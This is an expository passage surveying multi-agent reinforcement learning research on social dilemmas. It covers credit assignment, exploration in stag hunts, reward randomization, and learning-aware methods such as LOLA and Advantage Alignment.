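uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N−1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N−1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

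The sums run over the other N−1 agents. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalises it for having more. This α is unrelated to the learning rate in Q-learning. Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these values, if one agent's running total is 3 and the other four have 1 each, its guilt penalty is 0.1 per step. If one agent has 1 and the other four have 3 each, its envy penalty is 10 per step, equal to the reward for ten apples.

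Guilt worked best in Cleanup. Groups of five guilty agents found arrangements in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt, because it makes apples grow for the others. Envy did not help there, because an envious agent can fine the free-riders, but fining them doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement. It was a poor guide because it depended on exactly where the apples were, which changed quickly. Envy brought a much larger improvement, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others when they took too much, and they learned restraint, but the group lost a great deal of its reward to fines.

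Hughes and colleagues then delayed the guilt or envy signal, so that the agent received it some time after the inequality that caused it. The benefit disappeared in both games. This is their main evidence about credit assignment. The delayed signal contained much the same penalties as the prompt one, so if the penalties had worked only by making defection less rewarding overall, a capable learner should have responded to the delayed signal too.

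The delay changed the payoffs a little, because discounting makes a late penalty count for less and penalties due after the episode ends may never take effect. Still, the timing itself probably mattered.

It is much harder to conclude that the agents learned to trace the original damage. The altered payoffs are part of the explanation, and Hughes and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on them. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator gets c and a defector gets a larger amount, d, and that a fraction p of the group cooperates. The average payoff is d − p(d−c), so a defector is ahead of the average by p(d−c). If guilt subtracts g times that lead, the defector's altered payoff is d − gp(d−c), which is less than c whenever gp is greater than 1. When enough others are cooperating, strong enough guilt therefore makes cooperation the better choice immediately, and the agent does not have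 to discover a distant consequence.

The guilt penalty can outweigh the value of an apple even though β is only 0.05, because the running total makes the penalty last. An agent that eats an apple while ahead of everyone incurs extra guilt on every later step until the apple fades from its total. Ignoring discounting, this adds up to 0.05/(1−γλ), which is more than the apple is worth if γλ is above 0.95. So the experiment both made the signal earlier and changed the payoffs, and the delay test shows only that the changed payoffs did not work without the early timing.

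A cleaner test would provide the signal earlier and leave the overall payoffs almost unchanged. Al Omari and colleagues came close to this in a cooperative version of their survival game, where three agents with different jobs shared all rewards. Most of the fully trained agents died of thirst or hunger, because the effects of not collecting food and water appeared only many steps later. The researchers then added 0.1 to an agent's reward for each unit of food or water it gained and subtracted 0.1 for each unit it lost. Over an episode, these amounts add up to 0.1 times the net change in its stocks, so an agent can't profit by gaining and losing food repeatedly. Returns rose noticeably with this change. Since no agent had a selfish incentive to begin with, this is better evidence than the inequity experiments that late consequences hold learners back.

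Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, objected that inequity-averse agents compare only rewards they have already received. Their own agents used future returns instead, and earned more as a group than inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest. But these agents also valued one another's rewards directly, so the improvement may have come from altruism rather than from using future returns.

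### Hidden gifts

Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, designed a task in which no agent gains anything by being selfish. They named it the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

Two agents move around a four-by-four grid, and each sees only the nine squares centred on its own position. Each agent has its own locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its door. If both doors are open, each agent gets another 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps. The best plan is for one agent to open its door and then drop the key so that the other can use it. The first agent no longer needs the key by then, so it loses nothing by dropping it. Malenfant and Richards call this a hidden gift because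 the partner cannot tell whether the key it finds has already been used.

They trained nine kinds of learner. Two were independent learners, one using a plain policy gradient method and the other PPO, a version that limits how far the policy can change in each update. The other seven were methods designed for groups of agents. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random, which did so in only a few per cent of episodes. Several stopped dropping the key entirely. Others learned to open their own doors but then almost never dropped the key.

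Such an agent was giving up a reward of 1 by keeping something it could not use, so this is a failure of learning in the sense used earlier, although an observer might well call the agent selfish. The failure is more striking than the one in the mushroom game because the first agent does not have to sacrifice anything, even in the short run.

Malenfant and Richards first told the agents whether their doors were open and whether they were holding the key, but this did not help. They then let each agent see its own last action. The plain policy gradient agents opened both doors far more often than random agents, although their success varied a lot. The other methods tested with this information still failed, including MAPPO, a version of PPO for groups of agents.

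Showing the agents one previous action was enough because their networks had memory and could build up a record over time. Showing the last eight actions worked about as well. When Malenfant and Richards shuffled those eight into a random order, success fell almost to zero. The agents evidently needed to know the order of events, which makes sense because dropping the key helps only after opening the door. An agent that could not tell it had dropped the key had little chance of connecting the drop with a later reward.

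In a variation with a single agent, one key and one door, the agent could learn the task using either plain policy gradients or PPO, so finding and using the key was not the main obstacle, though a Q-learning agent never got above 50 per cent. Penalising agents for keeping the key after opening their doors backfired, since they seemed to avoid the key altogether. When Malenfant and Richards gave a bonus of 1 for dropping the key at the right time, policy gradient agents that could see their own actions improved faster but still struggled.

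That last result suggests that tracing the late reward isn't the only difficulty, because if it were, an immediate reward for the correct action should have come close to solving the task. The late reward also depends on the partner learning to pick up the dropped key and use it, and the partner's behaviour keeps changing during training. So although the Manitokan task removes greed from the problem, it doesn't completely separate credit assignment from the difficulty of learning alongside another learner.

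Malenfant and Richards therefore added a correction to the policy gradient, meant to account for how the shared reward depends on a changing partner. The version that worked best used only the agent's own policy. It made success more consistent, but it requires the designer to separate the shared and individual parts of the reward. LOLA, an established learning-aware method, doesn't need that separation but uses the partner's policy. It reached similar typical success rates but was less stable.

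### Planning with a learned model

An agent that can predict how a patch will regrow might have much less trouble with delayed rewards. *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo, 2023) tested this with two agents and a single patch of apples. It used DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a compressed model of its surroundings and trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. The agent can therefore train on the same delayed consequence many times without waiting for it to happen in the game.

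Over 2,000 training episodes, the DreamerV2 agents clearly outperformed agents using either PPO or R2D2, a Q-learning method with memory. The model-free agents repeatedly stripped the patch of apples. The DreamerV2 agents waited for the other apples to grow back when only one was left.

This result may not mean that the agents solved temporal credit assignment, because they had also learned to attack each other with a beam that temporarily removed the target. Their models predicted such attacks, which Ríos and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents had learned that a smaller population is good for them. In the experiments by Perolat and colleagues, the same tactic had kept the apples from running out without any world model. Ríos and colleagues did not report a version without the beam, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from restraint. Two agents are also an easy case, since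 each bears half the loss from overpicking. The model-free methods usually need more experience, so 2,000 episodes may have been too few for them.

More recent work suggests that looking further ahead does not reliably lead to cooperation. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) compared agents that considered only the current round of a two-action game with agents that planned two or three rounds ahead. When both partners gave the same weight to each other's interests, deeper planning slightly reduced mutual cooperation in some settings. Planning can change an agent's first move only if the agent predicts that its partner will respond differently to different moves. In these games, the agents predicted that cooperating now would bring little extra cooperation later, so the deeper planners leaned towards defection. Similarly, an agent that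 could perfectly predict the apple supply could still strip a patch if it expected its partners to do so anyway.

A model of the partner can therefore matter as much as a model of the environment. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents are tested in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. They have a single network that learns to predict what comes next in the history of play, and they use its predictions to choose better actions. Because the network takes the whole history as input, it can learn how a partner tends to respond to the agent's actions.

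*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the theory behind this design. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it can use what it knows about itself to predict partners that work in a similar way. Its own decision to cooperate is then evidence that a similar partner will cooperate too. An agent that expects its partner's probability of cooperating to match its own will prefer to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because it takes into account the link between its choice and its partner's, which an independent learner's update leaves out. This reasoning would work even in a single round, where there is no late consequence to trace.

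## Finding cooperation by trial and error

An agent can trace a delayed reward to its cause only after the reward arrives. The argument's third premise is that in many social dilemmas, chance alone hardly ever produces the reward for cooperating. This is partly a matter of probability, because cooperation is rewarded only when several agents cooperate at once, and often only if they keep doing so.

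### Exploring alone

Once the agents in Cleanup have learned to wait in the field for apples, one of them will still occasionally explore and clean a little of the river. It loses some time in the field, and unless others happen to clean as well, no apples appear, so its learning rule makes cleaning less likely. The agent correctly learns that cleaning alone is a waste of effort, but it doesn't learn what the agents would gain by cleaning together.

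Suppose five agents each try the cooperative act in 5 per cent of steps, independently of one another. All five cooperate at once with probability 0.05⁵, or in about 3 of every 10 million steps. If three are enough, as Guo and colleagues found in Cleanup, enough agents cooperate about once in 860 steps. When one agent tries cooperating, the chance that at least two of the other four are doing the same is only 1.4 per cent. The agent therefore sacrifices reward without benefit about 70 times for every time it sees a benefit.

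Five per cent is also a high estimate. Leibo and colleagues had their agents act entirely at random at first and cut the rate of random actions to 10 per cent during training. Their agents had eight actions, so by the end they tried any particular action at random in only 1.25 per cent of steps. Three out of five such agents would try the same particular action in the same step about once in 52,000 steps.

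Cooperation that has to last for several steps is much rarer. The chance that at least three of the five agents clean falls from one in 860 to about one in 750,000 if they have to do so for two steps running, and to about one in 640 million for three. Real learners do better, since a neural network that favours an unusual action in one situation tends to favour it in similar ones. Agents also cooperate at the same time far more often early in training, when they all still behave randomly. If each of five agents cooperates half the time, all five do so together once in 32 steps. But the agents also learn from all the occasions when one cooperates and too few others join in, which discourages cooperation.

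### The stag hunt as a test

The stag hunt is a good test of whether learners can miss cooperation that they would have preferred to keep. Impatience can't explain a failure to cooperate in this game. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) points out that joint hunting is already an equilibrium of a single round, so letting the players respond to each other's past moves cannot add a better equilibrium.

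Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved how badly ordinary learners can do in this game. They write its payoffs as follows, with a > b ≥ d > c:

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | a, a | c, b |
| **A hunts hares** | b, c | d, d |

Let y be the probability that B hunts the stag. By choosing the stag over a hare, A gains a − b if B is hunting it too and loses d − c if B isn't. A policy gradient learner therefore hunts the stag more often only if

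(a − b)y > (d − c)(1 − y).

Let ε = (a − b)/(d − c), the possible gain as a fraction of the possible loss. The condition becomes y > 1/(1+ε), and the same threshold applies to B. With a = 4, b = 3, d = 1 and c = −10, the gain is 1 and the loss is 11, so each agent learns to hunt the stag more often only if its partner already hunts it more than 11/12 of the time.

Their theorem covers two policy gradient learners that play single rounds. It assumes that ε is between 0 and 1 and that each agent's starting probability of hunting the stag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The chance that they end up hunting the stag together is then at most

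(2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²).

If both agents start below the threshold, both hunt the stag less, which gives each an even stronger reason to stop. So they can learn to cooperate only if at least one starts above it. The chance that both start below is 1/(1+ε)², and subtracting this from 1 gives the formula. The limit is about 16 per cent for c = −10 and about 2 per cent for c = −100.

Even these figures overstate the chance of cooperation, because they count every start with one agent above the threshold, including those where its partner then brings it below. If both agents follow the exact gradient at the same speed, they learn to hunt the stag only when their starting probabilities add up to more than twice the threshold. That happens in 1 start in 72 for c = −10 and about 1 in 5,200 for c = −100. A neural network usually starts nearer to even odds, well below either threshold.

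Tang and colleagues also ran PPO with the penalty c set at −5, −20, −50 and −100. Over ten runs at each setting, the agents rarely reached the stag, and they reached it less often as the penalty grew.

Some stag hunts are easier than this. In Leibo and colleagues' version, the payoffs are 4 for hunting together, 1 for joint defection, 3 for deserting a partner and 0 for hunting alone. Hunting the stag therefore gains an agent 1 if its partner also hunts and loses it 1 if not, so the threshold is one half, and by the same calculation half of all random starts lead to the stag. With a penalty of 100, most people paired with a stranger would probably choose hares too. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) shows the effect of caution directly. In its stag hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, the least risk-averse agents earned team returns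 near 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hares for about 20. But the agents that hunted the stag lost much more when a partner began to behave erratically.

The theorem supports a slightly different claim from the third premise. Agents that start with even odds of hunting the stag hunt it together in a quarter of rounds at first, so they often see the reward of cooperation. They learn to avoid the stag because they lose more by hunting it alone than they gain by hunting it together. The rarity of successful cooperation and the losses from failed attempts are separate obstacles, and a game can have either or both.

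Larger groups can also struggle to find cooperation by trial and error. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested a game in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each player receives the lowest effort in the group times a multiplier A, minus their own effort. Raising effort from 4 to 5 helps only if the other four players all choose 5, which happens on average once in 1,296 rounds when they choose at random. The learners coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when A was high and every agent also valued the group's average reward, so selfishness alone cannot explain the failure.

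### Training on altered rewards

If a game's payoffs steer learners away from cooperation, a designer can train them on different payoffs first. Tang and colleagues propose reward randomization, which draws N random versions of the payoff table, trains a fresh pair of agents on each, then tests all the pairs in the original game and keeps the best one. In some of the random tables, hunting the stag is attractive and safe, so agents learn to do it easily.

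If a pair of agents trains on each of N versions of the game, with every payoff drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the probability that at least one pair learns to hunt together is provably at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. Ten versions are enough for a 99 per cent chance, however severe the penalty in the original game. Restarting ordinary training also works eventually, but it takes more restarts as the penalty grows.

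In a ten-round stag hunt with a penalty of 50 for hunting the stag alone, PPO agents trained on the true payoffs scored a combined 20, the same as if they had hunted only hares. Other agents trained on a modified game that gave a reward of 4 for hunting the stag together and 0 for everything else. When they returned to the original game, they scored about 75 out of a possible 80.

Tang and colleagues tested whether ordinary learners only needed to explore better. They used several larger games, including a two-agent version of Agar.io, an online game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can surround prey together, but the larger agent may eat the smaller one. Agents lost reward for losing mass in the standard version of the game but not in the aggressive version. One comparison method gave the agents extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Another trained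 as many separate policies as reward randomization did and kept the best.

| Average reward per agent | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Bonus for unfamiliar situations | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Many policies, best kept | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Reward randomization, then further training | 4.3 | 8.9 |

The bonus and the parallel runs each occasionally led to cooperation in the standard version, but neither did in the aggressive version. Part of the 8.9 did not come from teamwork. Being eaten carried no penalty there, so the agents also took turns feeding parts of themselves to each other, and the eater collected a reward each time.

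These agents end up cooperating under their original selfish rewards with no contract or reputation system, so their earlier failure doesn't show that such supports are necessary. But somebody had to control both agents' training and choose which pair to keep. Two companies training their agents separately could not do this without some agreement.

### When cooperating takes skill

To cooperate on a grid, both agents have to be in the right place at the right time. Peysakhovich and Lerer put two agents on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. A plant was worth 1 point. The stag was worth 5 points to each agent if both stepped on it at the same moment, but an agent that stepped on it alone lost points. Because the stag chased the nearest agent, an agent moving at random usually met it alone and learned to keep away. When the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt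 it because they so rarely landed on it together.

The same paper also tests a game about ripening plants, where agents can easily discover cooperation by chance. An agent that picks a young plant gets 1 point, while picking a mature plant gives both agents 2. Cooperating only requires waiting, and agents that wander at random will often pick mature plants. Making just one agent care about its partner's reward helped in this game but made little difference in the stag game.

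Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, changed how hard cooperation was to carry out but kept the payoffs the same. They built eight versions of the stag grid by varying whether the agents started in fixed or random positions, whether the stag did, and whether the stag moved towards the nearest agent or wandered randomly. Catching the stag together gave each agent a reward of 25, a plant gave 2, and an agent that met the stag alone lost 1.

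Independent PPO agents learned to hunt together much of the time in five of the eight versions of the stag hunt. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, they settled on collecting plants and earned a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. Tuning the learning settings and training for 12 times as long, up to 48 million steps, did not help.

This probably happens because a wandering stag is hard to catch on purpose. A stag that chases the agents comes to them, so they can stand together and wait for it, as Tang and colleagues saw agents do in a similar game. Risk is a poor explanation, because hunting the stag gains 23 if the partner also hunts and loses 3 if it doesn't. By the threshold formula, hunting is worthwhile if the partner hunts more than 3/26 of the time, or about 12 per cent.

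Yasir and colleagues also trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their total reward. It failed in the same three versions. Exploitation and mistrust cannot explain the failure of a policy that controls both agents, so this is unusually clear evidence that learners can miss cooperation simply because it is hard to find.

Agents could still learn to hunt the wandering stag together, and they scored more when they did. They learned to hunt when they were first trained for 500 rounds of updates with no reward for plants and a small penalty for each step that passed. After another 500 rounds with the original rewards, pairs of these agents averaged between 8 and 15 points each, compared with about 2 for pairs that had only ever learned to forage.

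### Gathering and Wolfpack

Cooperation is not always harder to learn than defection. Leibo and colleagues showed this in 2017 with two games, each played by two agents. Both agents learned with deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to compute the estimates in Q-learning.

In Gathering, the agents collect apples that reappear after a delay. Each agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hitting the other agent gives no direct reward, but removing it leaves all the apples to the attacker. Defecting in this game means using the beam often, and cooperating means gathering apples peacefully. Agents learned to attack when apples were scarce but were mostly peaceful when apples were plentiful.

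In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When either catches it, each wolf within a set distance of the capture gets a reward, which is larger if both are that close. A wolf defects by hunting alone. The agents found two ways to cooperate. Some wolves met first and hunted as a pair, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

When Leibo and colleagues worked out the payoffs between trained cooperators and trained defectors, both games could take the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Changing the agents nevertheless had different effects in the two games:

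| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More defection | Less defection |
| Higher discount factor | More defection | More defection |
| Larger store of past experience | Less defection | Less defection |

They explain the first row by how complicated each policy is. A peaceful gatherer can almost ignore the other agent, while an attacker has to track and hit a moving target, so a bigger network mainly helps attackers. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but a pair hunting together has to coordinate. The network-size results support the idea that agents tend towards whichever policy is easier to learn, though they don't measure exploration directly.

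The second row complicates the argument about patience. In the repeated games discussed earlier, a patient agent had more reason to cooperate because it cared about losing its partner's cooperation. In Gathering, an attacker gives up time now to remove a rival and collect uncontested apples later, so a patient agent is more willing to attack. Patient agents stayed peaceful only when apples were very abundant. Leibo and colleagues don't offer a similar explanation for Wolfpack.

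More experience helped agents cooperate in both games, probably because they got better at dodging in Gathering and had more chances to learn to hunt together in Wolfpack. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, agents with many neighbours faced so many different situations that they had too little experience of each, and cooperation was highest at an intermediate number of neighbours. Higher learning rates helped agents with many neighbours cooperate but reduced cooperation among agents with few.

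### When more exploration helps

If agents discover cooperation by chance too rarely, one might make them explore more. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this works completely. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 5. If either defects, the world degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening in each step.

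The agents learn by an actor-critic method with an added reward for unpredictability, whose strength is η. Let z be the logarithm of the odds that an agent cooperates, and let D be how much more it currently expects to earn by cooperating than by defecting, counting future rewards. Then z changes at the rate

D − ηz.

Without exploration, η is 0, and an agent that expects less from cooperating than from defecting keeps lowering z, so it becomes more and more likely to defect. With exploration, the second term pulls z back towards even odds, so a strong preference lasts only while the difference in value is large enough to sustain it.

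For an agent whose partner almost always defects, D is close to −1, the loss from cooperating. If η is 0.5, z settles where the agent cooperates roughly 12 per cent of the time, and the pair stays near defection. If η is 1.5, the agent still cooperates about a third of the time when D is −1. When both agents do this, they cooperate together in about 12 per cent of the rounds played in the good state. This preserves the good state often enough to raise D, so both agents cooperate more, which raises D again.

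With γ at 0.9 and η at 0.5, only about half of all starting policies led to cooperation. With η at 1.5, all of them did, except those that completely ruled out an action. Raising η further reversed some of this gain, because exploration weakens a preference for cooperating as well as one for defecting. Under the same equations, agents with η at 5.5 cooperate only slightly more than half the time.

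This is an exception to the third premise, but the conditions are favourable. There are only two agents, cooperating takes a single action, and the amount of exploration that works is far above 5 per cent. The theory also assumes that agents estimate the value of each action accurately before their policies change much, so they never have to discover what cooperation is worth, which the learners on the stag grids could not do. The role of exploration here is to keep agents from becoming fixed in defection.

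Geng and colleagues warn that making single actions more random may not produce the long, coordinated behaviour that sequential social dilemmas need. Exploring with whole strategies might work better. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated players who could signal an intention to cooperate before each game. These players mostly copied successful neighbours, but occasionally picked a complete strategy at random from a list of eight. Cooperation peaked when they picked at random about once in 1,000 updates. Moderate exploration broke up groups of defectors, which allowed small clusters of cooperators to form and spread. Exploration barely helped when every player interacted with every other. The players also learned by copying, whereas a Q-learner learns from its own rewards, so their best exploration rate is a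 poor guide to the best rate for a Q-learner.

### When exploration breaks cooperation

Agents keep exploring at random after they have learned to cooperate. Suppose two agents have a joint routine of 20 steps that any slip ruins, and exploration makes each agent slip in 5 per cent of steps. They complete the routine 13 per cent of the time. Five agents would complete it less than 1 per cent of the time. The exploration that agents need to find a long routine can therefore prevent them from benefiting from it, which is one reason experimenters usually reduce exploration as training goes on.

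*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* measured cooperation across the full range of exploration rates. Its Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours on a grid and valued their reputations as well as their payoffs. Slightly raising a very low exploration rate increased cooperation a little, because agents could correct early mistakes. At intermediate rates, random defections broke up cooperative neighbourhoods and cooperation fell sharply. Near the maximum rate, cooperation rose again to about 50 per cent, but only because the agents were choosing almost entirely at random.

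Agents can also discover defection by exploring. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with the standard version of Agar.io, ordinary policy gradient agents learned to hunt and sometimes catch prey together. After one agent happened to eat the other and received a large immediate bonus, the agents became aggressive and ended up keeping apart and hunting alone.

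## Learning alongside partners who are also learning

When one of Tang and colleagues' Agar.io agents found that it could eat its partner, hunting together stopped being a good policy for the partner, although the rules of the game had not changed. An agent's best policy keeps changing because the other agents' policies keep changing, a problem researchers call non-stationarity. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, add that an agent partly causes these changes, since the others learn from games it plays in. According to the argument's fourth premise, independent learners end up defecting because they ignore both the changes in other agents' policies and their own part in causing them.

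### The first learning step

Suppose two agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far, and each remembers only the previous round. Each agent then has five probabilities of cooperating to learn, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Both agents start with all five at one half.

B cooperates half the time whatever A does. Cooperating therefore earns A an average of 1 (2 half the time and 0 the other half), and defecting earns it an average of 2. B's next move will be random too, so defecting doesn't reduce A's later rewards. The advantage of defecting is 1 at any discount factor, and the updates make both agents less likely to cooperate after every outcome.

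Patience can help A only if B responds to what A does. Let r be B's responsiveness, meaning how much more likely B is to cooperate after A has cooperated than after A has defected. If B looks only at A's last move, cooperating costs A 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2r. It is worthwhile when

2γr > 1.

Against tit-for-tat, r is 1 and A needs a γ above one half, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Against a random partner, r is 0 and no γ is high enough. If γ is 0.96, r must be above 0.52.

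The first step does not raise r. All four outcomes are equally common at the start, so B's chance of cooperating falls by the same amount after each of them, and B becomes less cooperative without becoming more responsive. Later steps create a little responsiveness, because mutual defection becomes the most common outcome and the agents reduce cooperation fastest after it. But this usually comes too late. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of independent learners in this game with γ at 0.96, and the agents learned to defect after every outcome. Their average payoff was 1.02 when 3 is added to all the paper's payoffs to match the table used here.

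Agents that start close to cooperation can also fail to sustain it. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, let agents predict each other's response before choosing, which makes reciprocity possible even in a single round. At the start, the agents cooperated about 95 per cent of the time when they predicted cooperation and about 5 per cent of the time when they predicted defection. Among ordinary gradient learners, cooperation started to decline after a few hundred updates, because each agent gains by retaliating less, which leaves its partner with less reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat has a similar weakness, as described earlier.

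So the fourth premise is right about this game, at least for two independent learners that start at random and meet only each other. Under the folk theorem, cooperation may be stable at their discount factor, but the reciprocity that would stabilise it does not exist when they start learning, and their updates do not lead them to develop it.

### Including the partner's next update

Foerster and colleagues changed the update itself. Their method, LOLA, was the first designed to shape what a partner learns. Let V_A and V_B be the two agents' expected returns, which depend on both agents' policy parameters, θ_A and θ_B. An independent learner moves θ_A in the direction that raises V_A while treating θ_B as fixed. A LOLA learner instead tries to maximise

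V_A(θ_A, θ_B + Δθ_B), where Δθ_B = η ∂V_B/∂θ_B.

Here Δθ_B is the step that B would take if it were an independent learner, and η is the assumed size of that step. For small steps, LOLA changes θ_A in proportion to

∂V_A/∂θ_A + η (∂V_A/∂θ_B)(∂²V_B/∂θ_A∂θ_B).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∂V_A/∂θ_B is how much A would gain from a change in B's policy, and the last factor is how much a change in A's policy would alter the direction of B's learning. (The full derivative has a further term for anticipating B's step without trying to influence it, which Foerster and colleagues left out.)

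A small example shows what the second term adds. Suppose A cooperates with probability x + r/2 after B has cooperated and x − r/2 after B has defected, so r is now A's responsiveness. B cooperates with probability y, and both agents are very patient. On average A cooperates with probability x + r(y − ½), so the average payoffs per round are

- for A: 1 + 2y − x − r(y − ½)
- for B: 1 + 2x + 2r(y − ½) − y.

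At random play, x and y are again one half and r is 0. A's payoff at this point falls by 1 for each unit increase in x and does not depend on r, so an independent learner lowers x and leaves r alone. B's incentive to raise y is 2r − 1, which increases by 2 for each unit of r, and A gains 2 for each unit of y. LOLA's extra term is therefore 4η for r and 0 for x. Like the independent learner, the LOLA learner becomes less generous overall, but it also becomes more responsive. This responsiveness benefits A only through its effect on what B will learn.

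In a single round without memory or prediction, there is no r to adjust. B's incentive to defect is 1 whatever A does, so the extra term is zero and LOLA learners defect like other learners.

In the repeated game, pairs of LOLA learners mostly reached tit-for-tat. With exact gradients, they played it with 81 per cent probability and earned 1.94 on average. With gradients estimated from sampled games, the figures were 66 per cent and 1.83. A LOLA learner paired with an independent learner earned 1.72 to its partner's 1.46, while two LOLA learners earned 1.96 each. An agent earned more with LOLA whichever of the two methods its partner used. An agent that went one level further and assumed its partner was itself a LOLA learner earned less against LOLA, at 1.83.

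Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, a sequential social dilemma in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but loses 2 points whenever its partner takes a coin of its colour. Independent learners took coins indiscriminately, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA learners took were of their own colour.

That result relied on each agent having access to its partner's exact policy parameters, which two competing companies would be unlikely to reveal to each other. When the agents had to estimate the parameters from their partner's moves, the share fell to about 60 per cent. LOLA is also inconsistent, because each learner models its partner as an independent learner even when the partner also uses LOLA.

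### Advantage Alignment

Later methods require less knowledge of how the partner learns. *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the partner tends to choose actions with a high value for it. If an agent begins to defect more often after its partner defects, defection becomes less valuable to the partner, which then learns to defect less. The agent can estimate this effect from the partner's rewards without calculating the partner's parameter update.

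Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a small change in the ordinary policy gradient. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average prospects in that situation. Where the ordinary policy gradient uses the agent's own advantage at step t, Advantage Alignment uses

Adv_self(t) + βγ × [ Σ γ^(t−k) Adv_self(k) ] × Adv_partner(t),

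where the sum covers all earlier steps k. Its parts work as follows:

- Adv_self(t) is the agent's ordinary advantage, so the agent still pursues its own reward.
- The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting most.
- Adv_partner(t) is how good the present step is for the partner.
- β is how strongly the partner's choices are assumed to follow their value to it. At β = 0 the agent is an independent learner again.

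The past appears in the formula because the agent's present behaviour determines what the partner's earlier actions were worth to the partner. Helping a partner now raises the value of what it did before, so the partner learns to do it more often. The agent wants that only if the earlier actions were good for the agent. The added term therefore has four cases:

| | The action helps the partner | The action harms the partner |
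|---|---|---|
| **The past has gone well for the agent** | More likely | Less likely |
| **The past has gone badly for the agent** | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose βγ is 0.5 and cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the sum over the past is +2, the total is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = +0.5, and the agent learns to cooperate more. If the sum is −2, the total is −1.5 and it learns to cooperate less. This is close to tit-for-tat, and Duque and colleagues' agents learned a very similar strategy in a 16-round prisoner's dilemma. Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's extra term has the same general form, under a technical condition on how the policies are parameterised.

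They also prove that the added term is zero at any equilibrium. The term therefore leaves a cooperative equilibrium in place, but it doesn't push agents out of permanent mutual defection once they have settled there.

Advantage Alignment has worked in larger games. In a negotiation game, two agents bid for items they valued differently. Ordinary PPO agents bid high for everything and earned little against each other. PPO agents that trained on the sum of both rewards did well together, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always bid the maximum. In a seven-player version of Harvest, on a scale where random play scores 0, five copies of the best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63 alongside two agents trained to overharvest. No other method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of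 ten training runs, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the method works.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that reliability. Its tournament of learning-aware methods left out Advantage Alignment and LOQA because neither passed the reproduction checks. Other researchers have continued to build on the formula. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends it to larger groups by summing the partner term over all the other agents, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models.

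### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Selfish agents trained to influence their partners can do better by extortion, rather than aiming to cooperate, when a partner simply adapts. Extortionate policies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012, make cooperating the partner's best reply but keep most of the benefit for the extorter.

Suppose A cooperates 70 per cent of the time after B cooperates and never after B defects. If B always defects, both earn 1. If B always cooperates, B earns 1.4 and A earns 2.3, which is more than either would get from mutual cooperation. A patient B that learns from its own reward will therefore learn to cooperate on these unfair terms.

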